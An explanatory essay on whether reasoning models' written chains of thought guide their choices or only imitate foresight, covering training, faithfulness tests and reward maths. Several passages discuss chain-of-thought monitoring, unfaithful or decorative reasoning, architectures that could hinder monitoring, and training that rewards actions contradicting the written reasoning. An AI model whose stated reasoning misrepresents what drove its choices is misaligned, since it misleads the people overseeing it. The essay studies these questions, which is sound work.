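# Written deliberation in reasoning models: foresight used or foresight imitated

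## What do reasoning models write before they choose?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before it gives an answer. When asked for a chess move, it may first write several pages of candidate moves, likely replies and second thoughts. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. The written deliberation is the part that names possible actions and sets out what would follow from each, and it looks much like the notes of a person planning ahead. According to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December 2026 study of business customers, reasoning models have been at the core of improvements in AI for two years.

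Hardly anyone disputes that written reasoning is associated with better answers, but people disagree about what the text does. A model may choose an action because of what it predicted the action would lead to and what that outcome is worth, which is foresight in the ordinary sense. Or it may write predictions because planners write them, while something else determines its choice, in which case the foresight is imitated. Both are possible because of how language models produce text.

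### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t), the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software around the network picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and then the network computes again on the longer text. A ten-page answer takes thousands of these steps.

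The model's own words become part of its input. Once it has written that the knight is lost, it generates every later token from a text that includes those words as well as the user's question. A written step can therefore contribute to the next one, but it won't necessarily, since the network may give an earlier sentence a lot of weight or almost none.

To get from the input text to the next token, the network computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes on a revised version. The network then computes the probabilities for the next token from the top layer's list for the latest token. A list of several thousand numbers can hold far more information than a single token. When a model writes that it will compare two moves, its hidden states may already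 encode a preference for one of them.

In a network with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the text determines the hidden states, apart from rounding. An experimenter who has the weights can change one word of the reasoning, run the network on the changed text and see whether the answer changes.

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes the benefit of written working to depth, meaning how far a model can get in a single step of computation. Even the best current models cannot solve a complex problem in one step, so they do the first part, write down the intermediate result, and use it as input for the next part. To multiply 47 by 36, a model can write that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and 47 times 6 is 282, and then only has to add the two numbers to reach 1,692. If the model really uses what it wrote, changing the written 282 to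 292 should change the answer to 1,702.

It is easier to tell whether a model uses its written reasoning when the task is arithmetic, because a model that skips the intermediate results will often get the answer wrong. A choice between actions may have only two or three sensible options, and a model can pick the good one without any working.

### How models came to write this way

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022 researchers found language models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning or just asked the model to think step by step. Reasoning models write out their reasoning without being asked. Willison suggests in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that they can be seen as a specialised extension of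 the same technique.

Developers usually train reasoning models in three stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. For its GPT-5.2 models, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists public internet data, data from partner organisations, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. Text on that scale will include annotated chess games, strategy guides and forum threads where people weigh up what to do, so a model can learn the form of planning text well before anyone trains it to solve problems.

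The next stage is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the network examples of requests with good responses until it answers a request instead of continuing the text. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely, along with whatever reasoning they contained.

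The first well-known model of this type was OpenAI's o1, from September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. In OpenAI's account, o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones, and to try another approach when the current one failed. The post included sample chains of thought that show these behaviours, but it did not explain how to reproduce the training.

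The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and released the models as well. Its most telling experiment was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. DeepSeek's team suspected that human patterns of reasoning might hold the model back. They used a template that instructed the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules rewarded correct answers and the right format, regardless of what the reasoning said.

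Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer and came to include checks, reflections and alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In a sample that DeepSeek printed, the model breaks off partway through an equation, writes that this is an "aha moment" and starts to go over the problem again. DeepSeek's team took this as a sign that reinforcement learning alone can bring out advanced reasoning. They may be right, but the sample also fits another explanation. The model had already been trained on a lot of text in which people stop, doubt themselves and start over, so the reward may have made it reproduce that pattern more often.

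R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began training the full R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. A round of reinforcement learning followed, and then more supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 sounds like a person thinking aloud partly because DeepSeek wanted it to, for the sake of readers, so the tone of a trace is poor evidence about what the trace does.

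GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to roll out in September 2026, is a current example. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the outline above still applies. Developers can set Astra's reasoning effort to one of five levels, from low to max, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for programmers.

How such a setting works inside Astra is not public. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) shows that in GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, the setting is a short line in the system prompt, the instructions that go before the user's question. Training has taught the model to write more or less in response to that line. At the highest setting for DeepSeek's model, a program named DwarfStar adds a longer instruction, which tells the model to test its logic against "all potential paths, edge cases, and adversarial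 scenarios". A model given that instruction will naturally write paragraphs about what might happen next. These may be useful, but their presence shows first of all that the model followed the instruction.

Astra does, however, write out its reasoning less often than its predecessors did, which OpenAI says it did not intend, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Press reports in the same week described a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. The architecture seems to be a looped transformer, which passes a token through the same layers more than once before writing the next one, so it can do more computation between written words. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work,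 considers the loop a tiny change and disputes that it must obscure the chain of thought.

OpenAI followed Astra in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company says does better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out the same month, and its users cannot turn the reasoning off, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Models still normally work through problems in text, even if some now write less.

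### One trace, two readings

Here is an invented example from noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Number the squares 1 to 9, left to right, starting from the top row. The opponent, X, holds two opposite corners, 1 and 9. The model plays O, holds the centre, 5, and has to move. It writes:

> X has 1 and 9, I have 5. I could take the corner, 3. Then I threaten 7, so X has to play 7. But now X has 1, 7 and 9 and can finish at 4 or at 8, and I can't stop both. Bad. What about the side, 2? Then I threaten 8, so X has to play 8. Now X only threatens 7, and I can block that. So I'll play 2.

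The analysis is correct that the corner loses and the side square holds the draw. The trace contains two candidate moves, a predicted reply to each, an evaluation of that reply, and a choice between them. The analysis also goes beyond the immediate result, which is the same for both moves because each puts two noughts in a line and threatens a third.

On one reading, the written prediction determined the move. The model had no firm preference when it began to write. It then wrote that X would get two threats at once after 3, and that sentence, now part of its input, turned it away from the corner. If it had written that X's reply would be harmless, it might well have played 3.

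The other reading is that the model imitated the way planners write, but its written reasoning did not determine the move. Taking a side square against two opposite corners is standard advice that very likely appeared many times in the pretraining data. The model's hidden states may have favored square 2 as soon as it read the position. The sentences about the corner would then be a justification after the fact, and the model would have played 2 whatever it wrote.

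Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher at Arizona State University with a background in planning algorithms, holds something close to a variant of this view in which the text helps but its meaning does not. His working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and that the written tokens make a good retrieval more likely. He compares it to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where it barely matters which words you mumble. If he is right, the talk of corners and threats in the example would help the model retrieve the standard advice, and the prediction about squares 4 and 8 would have no particular effect.

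Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI's technical staff, takes nearly the opposite view. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told the magazine. Kambhampati agrees that the models can work and marvels at some of the results, but he objects to the explanation.

The words people use for these systems make it harder to keep the question open. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", by which he meant giving part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND" and then assuming that it understands. "Thinking", "reasoning" and "deliberation" carry the same risk, so "deliberation" is best read here as a label for a kind of text.

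A model that uses its written predictions to choose a move and one that only imitates foresight can produce the same trace and the same move, so rereading the trace can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them takes an intervention, such as changing the predicted reply and checking whether the move changes too. The answer may also vary by position, since a model might recall its move in a familiar position and depend on its written predictions in an unfamiliar one.

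### Why most experiments use open models

Interventions of this sort require the actual text that the model wrote and read back, which outsiders cannot get for the best-known commercial models. When OpenAI launched o1, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, so the company could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users unpoliced text. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold raw traces.

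Commercial secrecy has become a stronger motive since then. A competitor can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation, and reasoning traces are especially valuable for this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, calls them a prime target. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described protecting exact reasoning traces as also a matter of cyber safety.

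A summary of a chain of thought cannot replace the original in an experiment. The model did not use the summary as input while it worked, so editing it cannot change the answer, and the summary may omit the sentence that mattered. Even people close to the models can confuse the two. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck about an OpenAI model's proof in the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, he replied that the company had released the chain of thought and anyone could look at it. According to the magazine, OpenAI had instead released a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

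Models with public weights have none of these obstacles. Their reasoning is ordinary text, separated from the final answer by special marker tokens. Ronacher describes how software detects these markers and sends the reasoning to a separate stream. Anyone who runs such a model can read everything it writes, cut or rewrite a passage, and have the model continue from there. They can also inspect its hidden states. DwarfStar switches the reasoning off by inserting the closing marker itself, so the model goes straight to its answer. This allows a direct comparison of the same model with and without reasoning.

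Researchers can't study the strongest models as closely as weaker ones. All the flagship releases that TecAdmin lists for November 2026 are closed, with no weights to download. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta acknowledged that negative findings about reasoning models, especially the smaller open ones, may not always apply to the latest commercial systems.

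## What would count as using foresight rather than imitating it?

Before testing whether a written prediction guides a choice, an experimenter needs to know what would count as guiding it. Biologists and philosophers worked on that question for animals and machines well before reasoning models existed.

In *Anticipatory Systems*, the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1985) called a system anticipatory if its present change of state depends on future circumstances and not merely on the present or the past. Organisms do this all the time by building predictive models of themselves and their surroundings and using the predictions to control what they do now. The cause of their behaviour is a prediction that already exists, not the future itself. Rosen observed that scientists had kept anticipation out of their studies partly because, read literally, it would let the future cause the present.

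Ron Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, quotes Rosen's fuller definition. An anticipatory system has a model inside it that predicts how the system or its surroundings will develop, and what the system does at one moment depends on what the model predicts for a later one. In symbols:

S(t+1) = F(S(t), S*(t+1))

In the equation S(t+1) = F(S(t), S*(t+1)), S(t) is the system's current state, S*(t+1) is the system's own prediction of its next state, and F is the rule that produces the next state from the two. A simple thermostat has only S(t). Chrisley insists that the equation must describe real causes, so a stone doesn't become an anticipatory system just because somebody decides to see it as one. The prediction must also be able to be wrong, as any representation must.

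Daniel Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, sorted creatures by how they find good actions. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes the ones whose behaviour is bad. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try actions out and repeat the ones that bring a reward, which works as long as an early mistake doesn't kill them. Popperian creatures first try actions in some kind of inner environment and discard the worst, which, as Karl Popper put it, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) describes this as testing options "offline". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have made, above all words.

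The inner environment has to contain accurate information about the world in a form that can rule actions out, but it doesn't have to be a small copy of the world. Consulting a coin before acting would be no better than blind trial and error, because the coin carries no such information. A flight simulator lets pilots make their mistakes safely, but Dennett thinks it would be just as Popperian to give them a book that explained everything they might meet in the cockpit, even if they learned less from it. The book example is encouraging for language models, which learned mostly from text.

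Popperian animals don't talk to themselves. They behave as if they had asked what to think about next, but Dennett warns against crediting them with the actual question. A reasoning model presents the opposite puzzle, because we can read its soliloquy but can't be sure that any filtering occurs. In his later *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett also warns against picturing the Popperian creature as a person who wisely builds and tests models on purpose. Real creatures lack that kind of understanding, and some cases fall between blind trial and error and offline testing. A standard for foresight should therefore not require understanding or awareness, and should allow for a system that meets it only in part.

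### Five conditions

Applied to written deliberation, these accounts suggest five conditions:

1. The text states an outcome of an action, and the statement could be true or false.
2. Such statements are right more often than chance.
3. Changing the stated outcome changes the choice.
4. The change comes from the meaning of the statement together with what the outcome is worth, and not from the mere presence of certain words.
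5. All this holds for unfamiliar actions and goals.

The noughts-and-crosses trace easily meets the requirement of a checkable outcome. It contains the claim that after the corner, 3, and X's reply at 7, X can finish at 4 or at 8, which anyone can check on a board. "The corner feels risky" would not meet the requirement. Chrisley raises the difficulty that any prediction can be read as a description of the present. An animal's inner state might mean that a predator will arrive in thirty seconds, or that a predator is thirty seconds away now. It may not matter which. In written deliberation the difference matters a little, because "3 is a weak square" could be a label from a strategy guide, while naming a reply predicts a sequence of events that may not happen.

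A model's predictions should be more accurate than a guess made without looking at the action, especially where the options lead to different results. If nine out of ten actions in a simulated house change nothing, a model that always writes "nothing will happen" is right 90% of the time but useless as a planner.

The third condition comes straight from Rosen. In an earlier paper, which Chrisley quotes, he wrote that "it is the prediction, rather than the initial data, which is the actual stimulus". Suppose a model picks the action whose written outcome is worth most:

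a* = argmax_a V(o(a))

Here o(a) is the outcome the model wrote for action a, and V is the value of an outcome: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In the trace, the corner loses and the side square, 2, draws, so the model plays 2. If an experimenter rewrites the passage so that the corner wins, the model should switch to the corner. If the rewritten passage has the corner losing one move later, the model should still play 2, since −1 is still less than 0. An unchanged choice counts against foresight only if the edit should have reversed the ranking. Because the model samples its words, the experimenter has to run each version many times and compare how often the model plays each square.

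Even then the result can mislead. A model that can work out the position itself may correct the false edited line and still play 2. Its choice would then seem not to depend on the prediction, even though the model had checked it.

The fourth condition is that the prediction affects the choice through its meaning, not just its wording. Chrisley points out that the physical state that carries an anticipation may affect behaviour through its physical properties as well as through what it represents. In a chain of thought, the wording plays the role of those physical properties. Writing "bad" next to a move may make the model less likely to choose it, whatever the rest of the sentence means, because players in the training data seldom choose a move they have just called bad. An experimenter can paraphrase or translate the prediction, which should not change the choice if the model is using the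 meaning. The experimenter can also change "X can finish" to "X can't finish", which reverses the meaning by altering one word, and check whether the choice changes.

Whether a model takes the value of an outcome into account needs a separate test. Suppose a model writes that the toll road takes 30 minutes and costs £6, while the old road takes 50 minutes and is free. Based on these same predictions, it should recommend the toll road to a user who is late and the old road to a user who has no money. If it recommends the toll road to both, its recommendations don't depend on the predictions in the way they appear to. Animal psychologists run a related test called outcome devaluation.

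Unfamiliar cases matter because a model could pass all these tests on chess by following a pattern. It has probably read thousands of passages in which a player notes that a move loses a piece and then chooses a different move. Dennett describes an experiment on rats that avoids this problem. In the 1930s and 1940s, behaviourists let rats explore a maze that contained no reward. When they later put in something the rats valued, those rats found it much faster than rats seeing the maze for the first time. The rats had learned the layout without being rewarded for it, so they must have picked up general information and used it for a goal they acquired afterwards. For a language model, the equivalent is an invented game with invented actions, for which the model has no standard advice to recall.

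A model can meet some of the five conditions and fail others. A model that reliably acts on false predictions fails only on accuracy. It is still planning, just as a walker with a bad map is still navigating. All five conditions concern predictions in the text, so a model that fails them may still have compared the outcomes in its hidden states and written something else.

### Where a skill came from

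Much of the scepticism about written deliberation is based on its origins. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest that models may be imitating "cultural routines" in their training data when they write human-sounding chains of thought. That's plausible, but it doesn't settle whether these routines affect the models' answers.

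A child can learn long multiplication by copying the teacher's layout. The child writes one partial product under the other, shifts the second row and adds, without knowing why the row is shifted. If someone alters a digit in one of the rows before the child adds them, the total will change too. The procedure also works on numbers the child has never seen. Another child writes the same rows but copies the total from a neighbour. Both learned by imitation, and you can't tell from their finished pages which of them can multiply.

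Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that people acquire much of their reasoning from the bottom up, by doing things and imitating others. Adults use rules of thumb whose principles they have never understood, and we don't usually consider those rules fake.

Defenders can't show that a model uses foresight by pointing to how it learned to deliberate, either. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to check its work during reinforcement learning, without anyone showing it worked examples first, but this doesn't prove that the checks catch errors.

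The comparison with the child is weak in one respect. A child who faithfully copies the layout of long multiplication can multiply, because the layout contains the whole method. But the form "if I do this, that will follow" doesn't supply the consequence, and a model needs information about the game, the road or the house to fill it in correctly. Copying the form of planning text therefore helps a model much less than copying the form of arithmetic, which is why accuracy is on the list.

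### Load-bearing and faithful

People who ask whether a chain of thought is "real" tend to confuse two properties. The text is load-bearing if altering it changes the answer, and decorative otherwise. It is faithful if it accurately reports how the model reached the answer. Text can have either property without the other, as these invented examples show.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
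| Load-bearing | A model multiplies 47 by 36, writes 282 and 1,410, and adds them. Changing 282 to 292 changes the answer to 1,702. | A model writes that applicant B has more experience than applicant A, and picks B. It wrote this only because B came first in the list. If an experimenter rewrites the sentence in favour of A, the model picks A. |
| Decorative | A model plays square 2 because that is the standard reply to two opposite corners, and writes exactly this. It plays 2 without the sentence as well. | A model's hidden states favour square 2 as soon as it has read the position. It then writes an analysis of the corner, and changing the analysis doesn't change the move. |

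The case people most often overlook is that of the job applicants. The order of the list led to the sentence about experience, which in turn contributed to the choice, but the order appears nowhere in the text. A model could meet all five conditions for foresight and still leave out something that influenced it, such as a hint in the user's question, because the conditions establish that a prediction guided the choice but don't rule out other influences.

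Text can help a model complete a task even when it conveys nothing. In an extreme example from 2024, researchers at New York University found that a string of dots could replace a readable chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. Kempt and Lavie note that the model needed either the dots or the reasoning on such a task. The dots help the computation but contain no predictions, so they fail the first condition.

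Showing that a text is decorative is also difficult. A person who works out a sum on paper may be able to get the same answer without the paper, even though they were using it. Similarly, a model that gives the same answer after an experimenter deletes its reasoning may have been using that reasoning but had a second route to the answer. Changing a prediction in the reasoning to a specific false one is a better test, because a model that uses the prediction can be misled by it.

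Faithfulness matters to someone who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust the model, but someone who only wants good decisions can do without it. Readers are easily reassured. Kambhampati and colleagues report a study from their own group in which people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, trusted its answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong.

### The positions in the dispute

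Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower claim than the title of their paper suggests. They accept that intermediate tokens, their neutral name for the chain of thought, improve accuracy. They ask whether the prompt and the tokens lead to the solution "in some logical way", beyond changing the probabilities of the next token. They leave aside whether the text resembles human thinking, which they consider hard to pin down. They grant that passages may make sense to a reader, but think this may be an accident of the training data.

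Their main evidence comes from models trained on mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the standard search algorithm A* explored it, and the path A* found. In some runs the researchers swapped the records, giving each maze the record from a different one. These models found correct paths about as often as models trained on the correct records, or more often. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. The researchers suspect that the models need a consistent pattern to fit and that the meaning of the record matters little. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the models trained on swapped records, but the records they wrote remained almost entirely invalid.

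These results show that a model can give accurate answers without valid steps, so accuracy alone is no reason to trust the steps. They are weaker evidence about a model that has learned from sound text. Swapping the training records changes how a skill arises, but it doesn't show what a trained model does with a prediction it has written. The maze models also learned only from mazes, whereas R1 first learned from a huge body of human writing in which conclusions often follow from what came before.

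Kambhampati and colleagues also object to DeepSeek's "aha moment". They argue that a person who says "aha" may have had a sudden change of mind, but a language model has no such internal state, and all that changes from one step to the next is one more token in the context. That's a good reason not to read "aha" as a report of insight, but it doesn't justify dismissing the rest of the text, because one token can matter a great deal, such as the digit that changes 282 to 292.

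Their own suggestion, which they call speculative, is to treat the chain of thought as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T there may be some extra text PA such that

P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

The inequality means that the model is more likely to solve the task when the extra text follows the prompt. PA need not be readable, and some unreadable strings reliably get models to break their rules. But a correct prediction about X's reply would also satisfy the inequality. The formula therefore covers both mumbling and foresight, which differ in whether the benefit disappears when the meaning of the text changes.

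In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) objects to calling what language models do "reasoning", which dictionaries and psychologists define as thinking about something logically and systematically. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that takes the current context, up to some maximum length, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Training fits these probabilities to the training data but does not enforce logic, so whatever looks like logic in the output is a statistical regularity. Højer would therefore replace "reasoning" with "inference", which already has a clear meaning in statistics and machine learning.

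Describing a reasoning model as a Markov process is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the model's predictions guide its choices. A chess program that searches through moves and keeps its notes in a finite memory is a Markov process too, and its predictions guide its moves. A training procedure can also produce a property it doesn't enforce.

Højer proposes two more useful measures. The first, ε, is the largest change in next-token probabilities caused by rewording a context while preserving its logic. The second, δ, applies when y follows from x by a rule of logic. The model should then give y a probability of at least 1 − δ after x, with δ as small as possible. These become measures of foresight when x contains a written prediction and y is the choice. A small ε would show that the prediction's wording has little effect on the choice. But ε would also be small if the model ignored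 the prediction, so it is informative only alongside edits that change the prediction's meaning. Højer reports no measurements yet and plans to start with small models trained on synthetic data.

Kempt and Lavie defend the opposite conclusion with a modest definition of reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. They hold that this can be purely a matter of behaviour, so a model that imitates the way people think through a problem, tests the paths it has written and corrects itself is reasoning, even without understanding. Their view has some merit, because a simulated calculation, unlike a simulated storm, gives the same result as a real one.

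A simulated calculation gives the sum, however, only if the simulated steps produce it. If the total is copied from elsewhere, the text is more like a picture of a calculation. Kempt and Lavie's argument rests on their claim that models learn from their own output. Their evidence is mostly that the models appear to correct themselves, but decorative text could give the same appearance. They do say that one wrong step will carry through to the final answer, which experimenters can check. They also doubt that the written steps put the network's underlying computation into words. In the terms used above, they think the text is load-bearing but don't claim it is faithful.

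Kempt and Lavie concede that simulated reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense, which matters for the fifth condition. They also discuss an objection by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that people bring causal expectations to the world while language models have only data. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people also go by experience and habit most of the time. This may be fair to the models, but it lowers the standard, because habits work well in familiar situations and foresight is useful in unfamiliar ones.

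Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models work better than language models without this training, that their text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside them, and that a lot of it is useless and can be removed. This is the easiest of the positions to accept, partly because it is compatible with so much. If half the sentences can be removed, the other half may still include the predictions on which the choice depends, but an average over the whole trace wouldn't show whether it does.

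Mitchell worries that a model could be right for the wrong reasons. She compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is useful although no one knows what statistical associations it relies on. Researchers can check a proof or a program without knowing how the model found it. Where checking is difficult, Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason". Her group found models solving analogy puzzles through superficial shortcuts. Tests on unfamiliar actions should expose such shortcuts, since a shortcut that works in one setting will usually fail in another.

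### The network or the network with its text?

Even if a model met the conditions, it would still be unclear whether the foresight belonged to the network alone or to the network together with its text. Chrisley requires a system's anticipations to be part of that system, and a written prediction is part of the system only if the system includes the text.

The second boundary fits the process better. Chrisley thinks of a system as a dense region of activity with relatively little activity at its edge. While a model deliberates, each token the network produces goes straight back in as input, and usually nothing else acts on the text until the answer arrives. Højer's formalism also supports this boundary, because it treats the text in the context window as the state and the network as the fixed rule that leads from one state to the next, and a rule by itself can't anticipate anything. Kambhampati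 and colleagues stress that a model carries no lasting state apart from its text, which strengthens the case for treating the two as a unit, though that wasn't their purpose.

When a network writes a single prediction, the information in it must already have been in the network, but this needn't hold over several steps. In the noughts-and-crosses example, the network can write X's forced reply first, then use it as input when it works out the double threat. Højer cites a mathematical result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can solve a strictly larger class of problems when they write out intermediate steps. A network can therefore look further ahead with its text than without it, although a proof about what is possible doesn't show that any particular model does so.

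Dennett's Gregorian creatures are in much the same position. Gregory observed that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also gives some to whoever uses it, and he counted words as mental tools. Someone who needs pencil and paper to see that a chess move loses has still foreseen the loss.

An experimenter can test whether a model's foresight depends on its written reasoning by switching that reasoning off. If the model plays a position equally well without it, the network can choose the move on its own, whether by foresight or remembered advice. If it plays worse, and the meaning of the missing predictions turns out to matter, the foresight belongs to the network and text together. When a model consults a chess engine about a move, its choice may depend on the engine's prediction in the way that using foresight requires, but the prediction's accuracy comes from the engine.

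## What does reinforcement learning reward in written deliberation?

Pretraining teaches a model the form of planning text, and reinforcement learning then makes some of that text more common and some rarer. Whether written predictions come to guide the model's choices depends partly on what earns the reward, which is usually only the final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setup, in which a checking program gives an output a reward of 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and developers may add a reward for correct formatting. A correct prediction halfway through the reasoning earns nothing by itself.

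### How the reward reaches the text

Suppose a model with weights θ reads a prompt x, writes a text z and then takes an action a. It writes z with probability π(z | x) and then takes a with probability π(a | x, z). The action earns a reward R(a). Averaged over everything the model might write and do, the reward is

J(θ) = Σ_z π(z | x) Q(z), where Q(z) = Σ_a π(a | x, z) R(a)

Q(z) is the average reward the model earns after it has written z. Training moves the weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Researchers call methods that do this policy gradient methods. By the product rule,

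∇J = Σ_z Q(z) ∇π(z | x) + Σ_z π(z | x) ∇Q(z)

The first sum changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes what it does after writing them. The first sum becomes clearer with some rearranging. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, it is an average over texts the model actually writes, so training can estimate it from samples. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and subtracting J from every Q(z) leaves the sum unchanged:

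Σ_z Q(z) ∇π(z | x) = E_z[(Q(z) − J) ∇log π(z | x)]

So the reward makes a text more common if the actions that follow it earn more than the model's average, and rarer if they earn less. The formula has no term for truth, so a true prediction is reinforced only if the model acts better after writing it than after writing something else, and a false prediction that leads to equally good actions is reinforced just as much. If the model acts the same way whatever it writes, Q(z) equals J for every text, and the reward doesn't push the text in any particular direction.

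The simplest version of the formula gives every possible text its own adjustable score s_z, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Then

∂J/∂s_z = π(z | x) (Q(z) − J)

Because of the factor π(z | x), training barely reinforces a text the model almost never writes, however useful that text would be. Training can only build on what the model already writes occasionally.

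In practice, training estimates the average reward from a small group of attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which used 16 attempts per question. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and we ignore the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so a false prediction in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the rest of the text. These accidental effects cancel out over many attempts, but text that has no effect on the answer can still become more or less common in the meantime.

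Real training has side effects that the formula leaves out. The same weights produce the text and the action, so an update that improves the actions may also change the wording. DeepSeek's objective also includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. For text that has no effect on the answer, this penalty weakly favours the wording the model already had. An attempt that hits the length limit before reaching an answer gets no reward, so training can also favour shorter reasoning regardless of its content.

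### Two doors

An invented example shows how accuracy and use depend on each other. A model faces two doors. One is safe and earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 0. The model first writes a forecast of which door is safe, and the forecast is right with probability p. With probability q the model follows its forecast, and otherwise it picks a door at random. Its expected reward is

J = qp + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5q(2p − 1)

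The derivative of expected reward with respect to forecast accuracy, p, is q, which is how often the model follows its forecasts. The derivative with respect to q is p − 0.5. The reward therefore does not push a model to improve forecasts it ignores (q = 0) or to follow forecasts that are no better than chance (p ≤ 0.5).

| Forecast right (p) | Forecast followed (q) | Expected reward | Push towards accuracy | Push towards following |
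|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

At p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, deliberation does only two points better than a coin toss, and both pushes are weak. At 0.9 and 0.9, they are several times stronger. A model that starts out slightly accurate and slightly inclined to follow its own text can therefore improve slowly at first and quickly later.

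When p is below one half, following the forecast lowers the reward, so training pushes the model to ignore it. Training still pushes the forecast towards accuracy, but that push shrinks as the model follows the forecast less. The outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose training changes p and q at rates equal to the two pushes. Then q² − (p − 0.5)² stays constant, because its two parts change at the same rate. Starting from p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, the forecasts reach 50% accuracy while the model still follows about 17% of them, and from there both numbers rise. Starting from p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the model stops following its forecasts when they are right about 33% of the time, and nothing improves them after that. In this simple version, the model recovers only if q is greater than 0.5 − p. Actual training is more complicated, but it can get stuck in the same way.

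A model that did the opposite of its forecasts would avoid this problem. If its forecasts were right 30% of the time, it would earn an average reward of 0.7. Training would therefore favour acting against the forecasts, even though every sentence of the deliberation would support the action the model didn't take.

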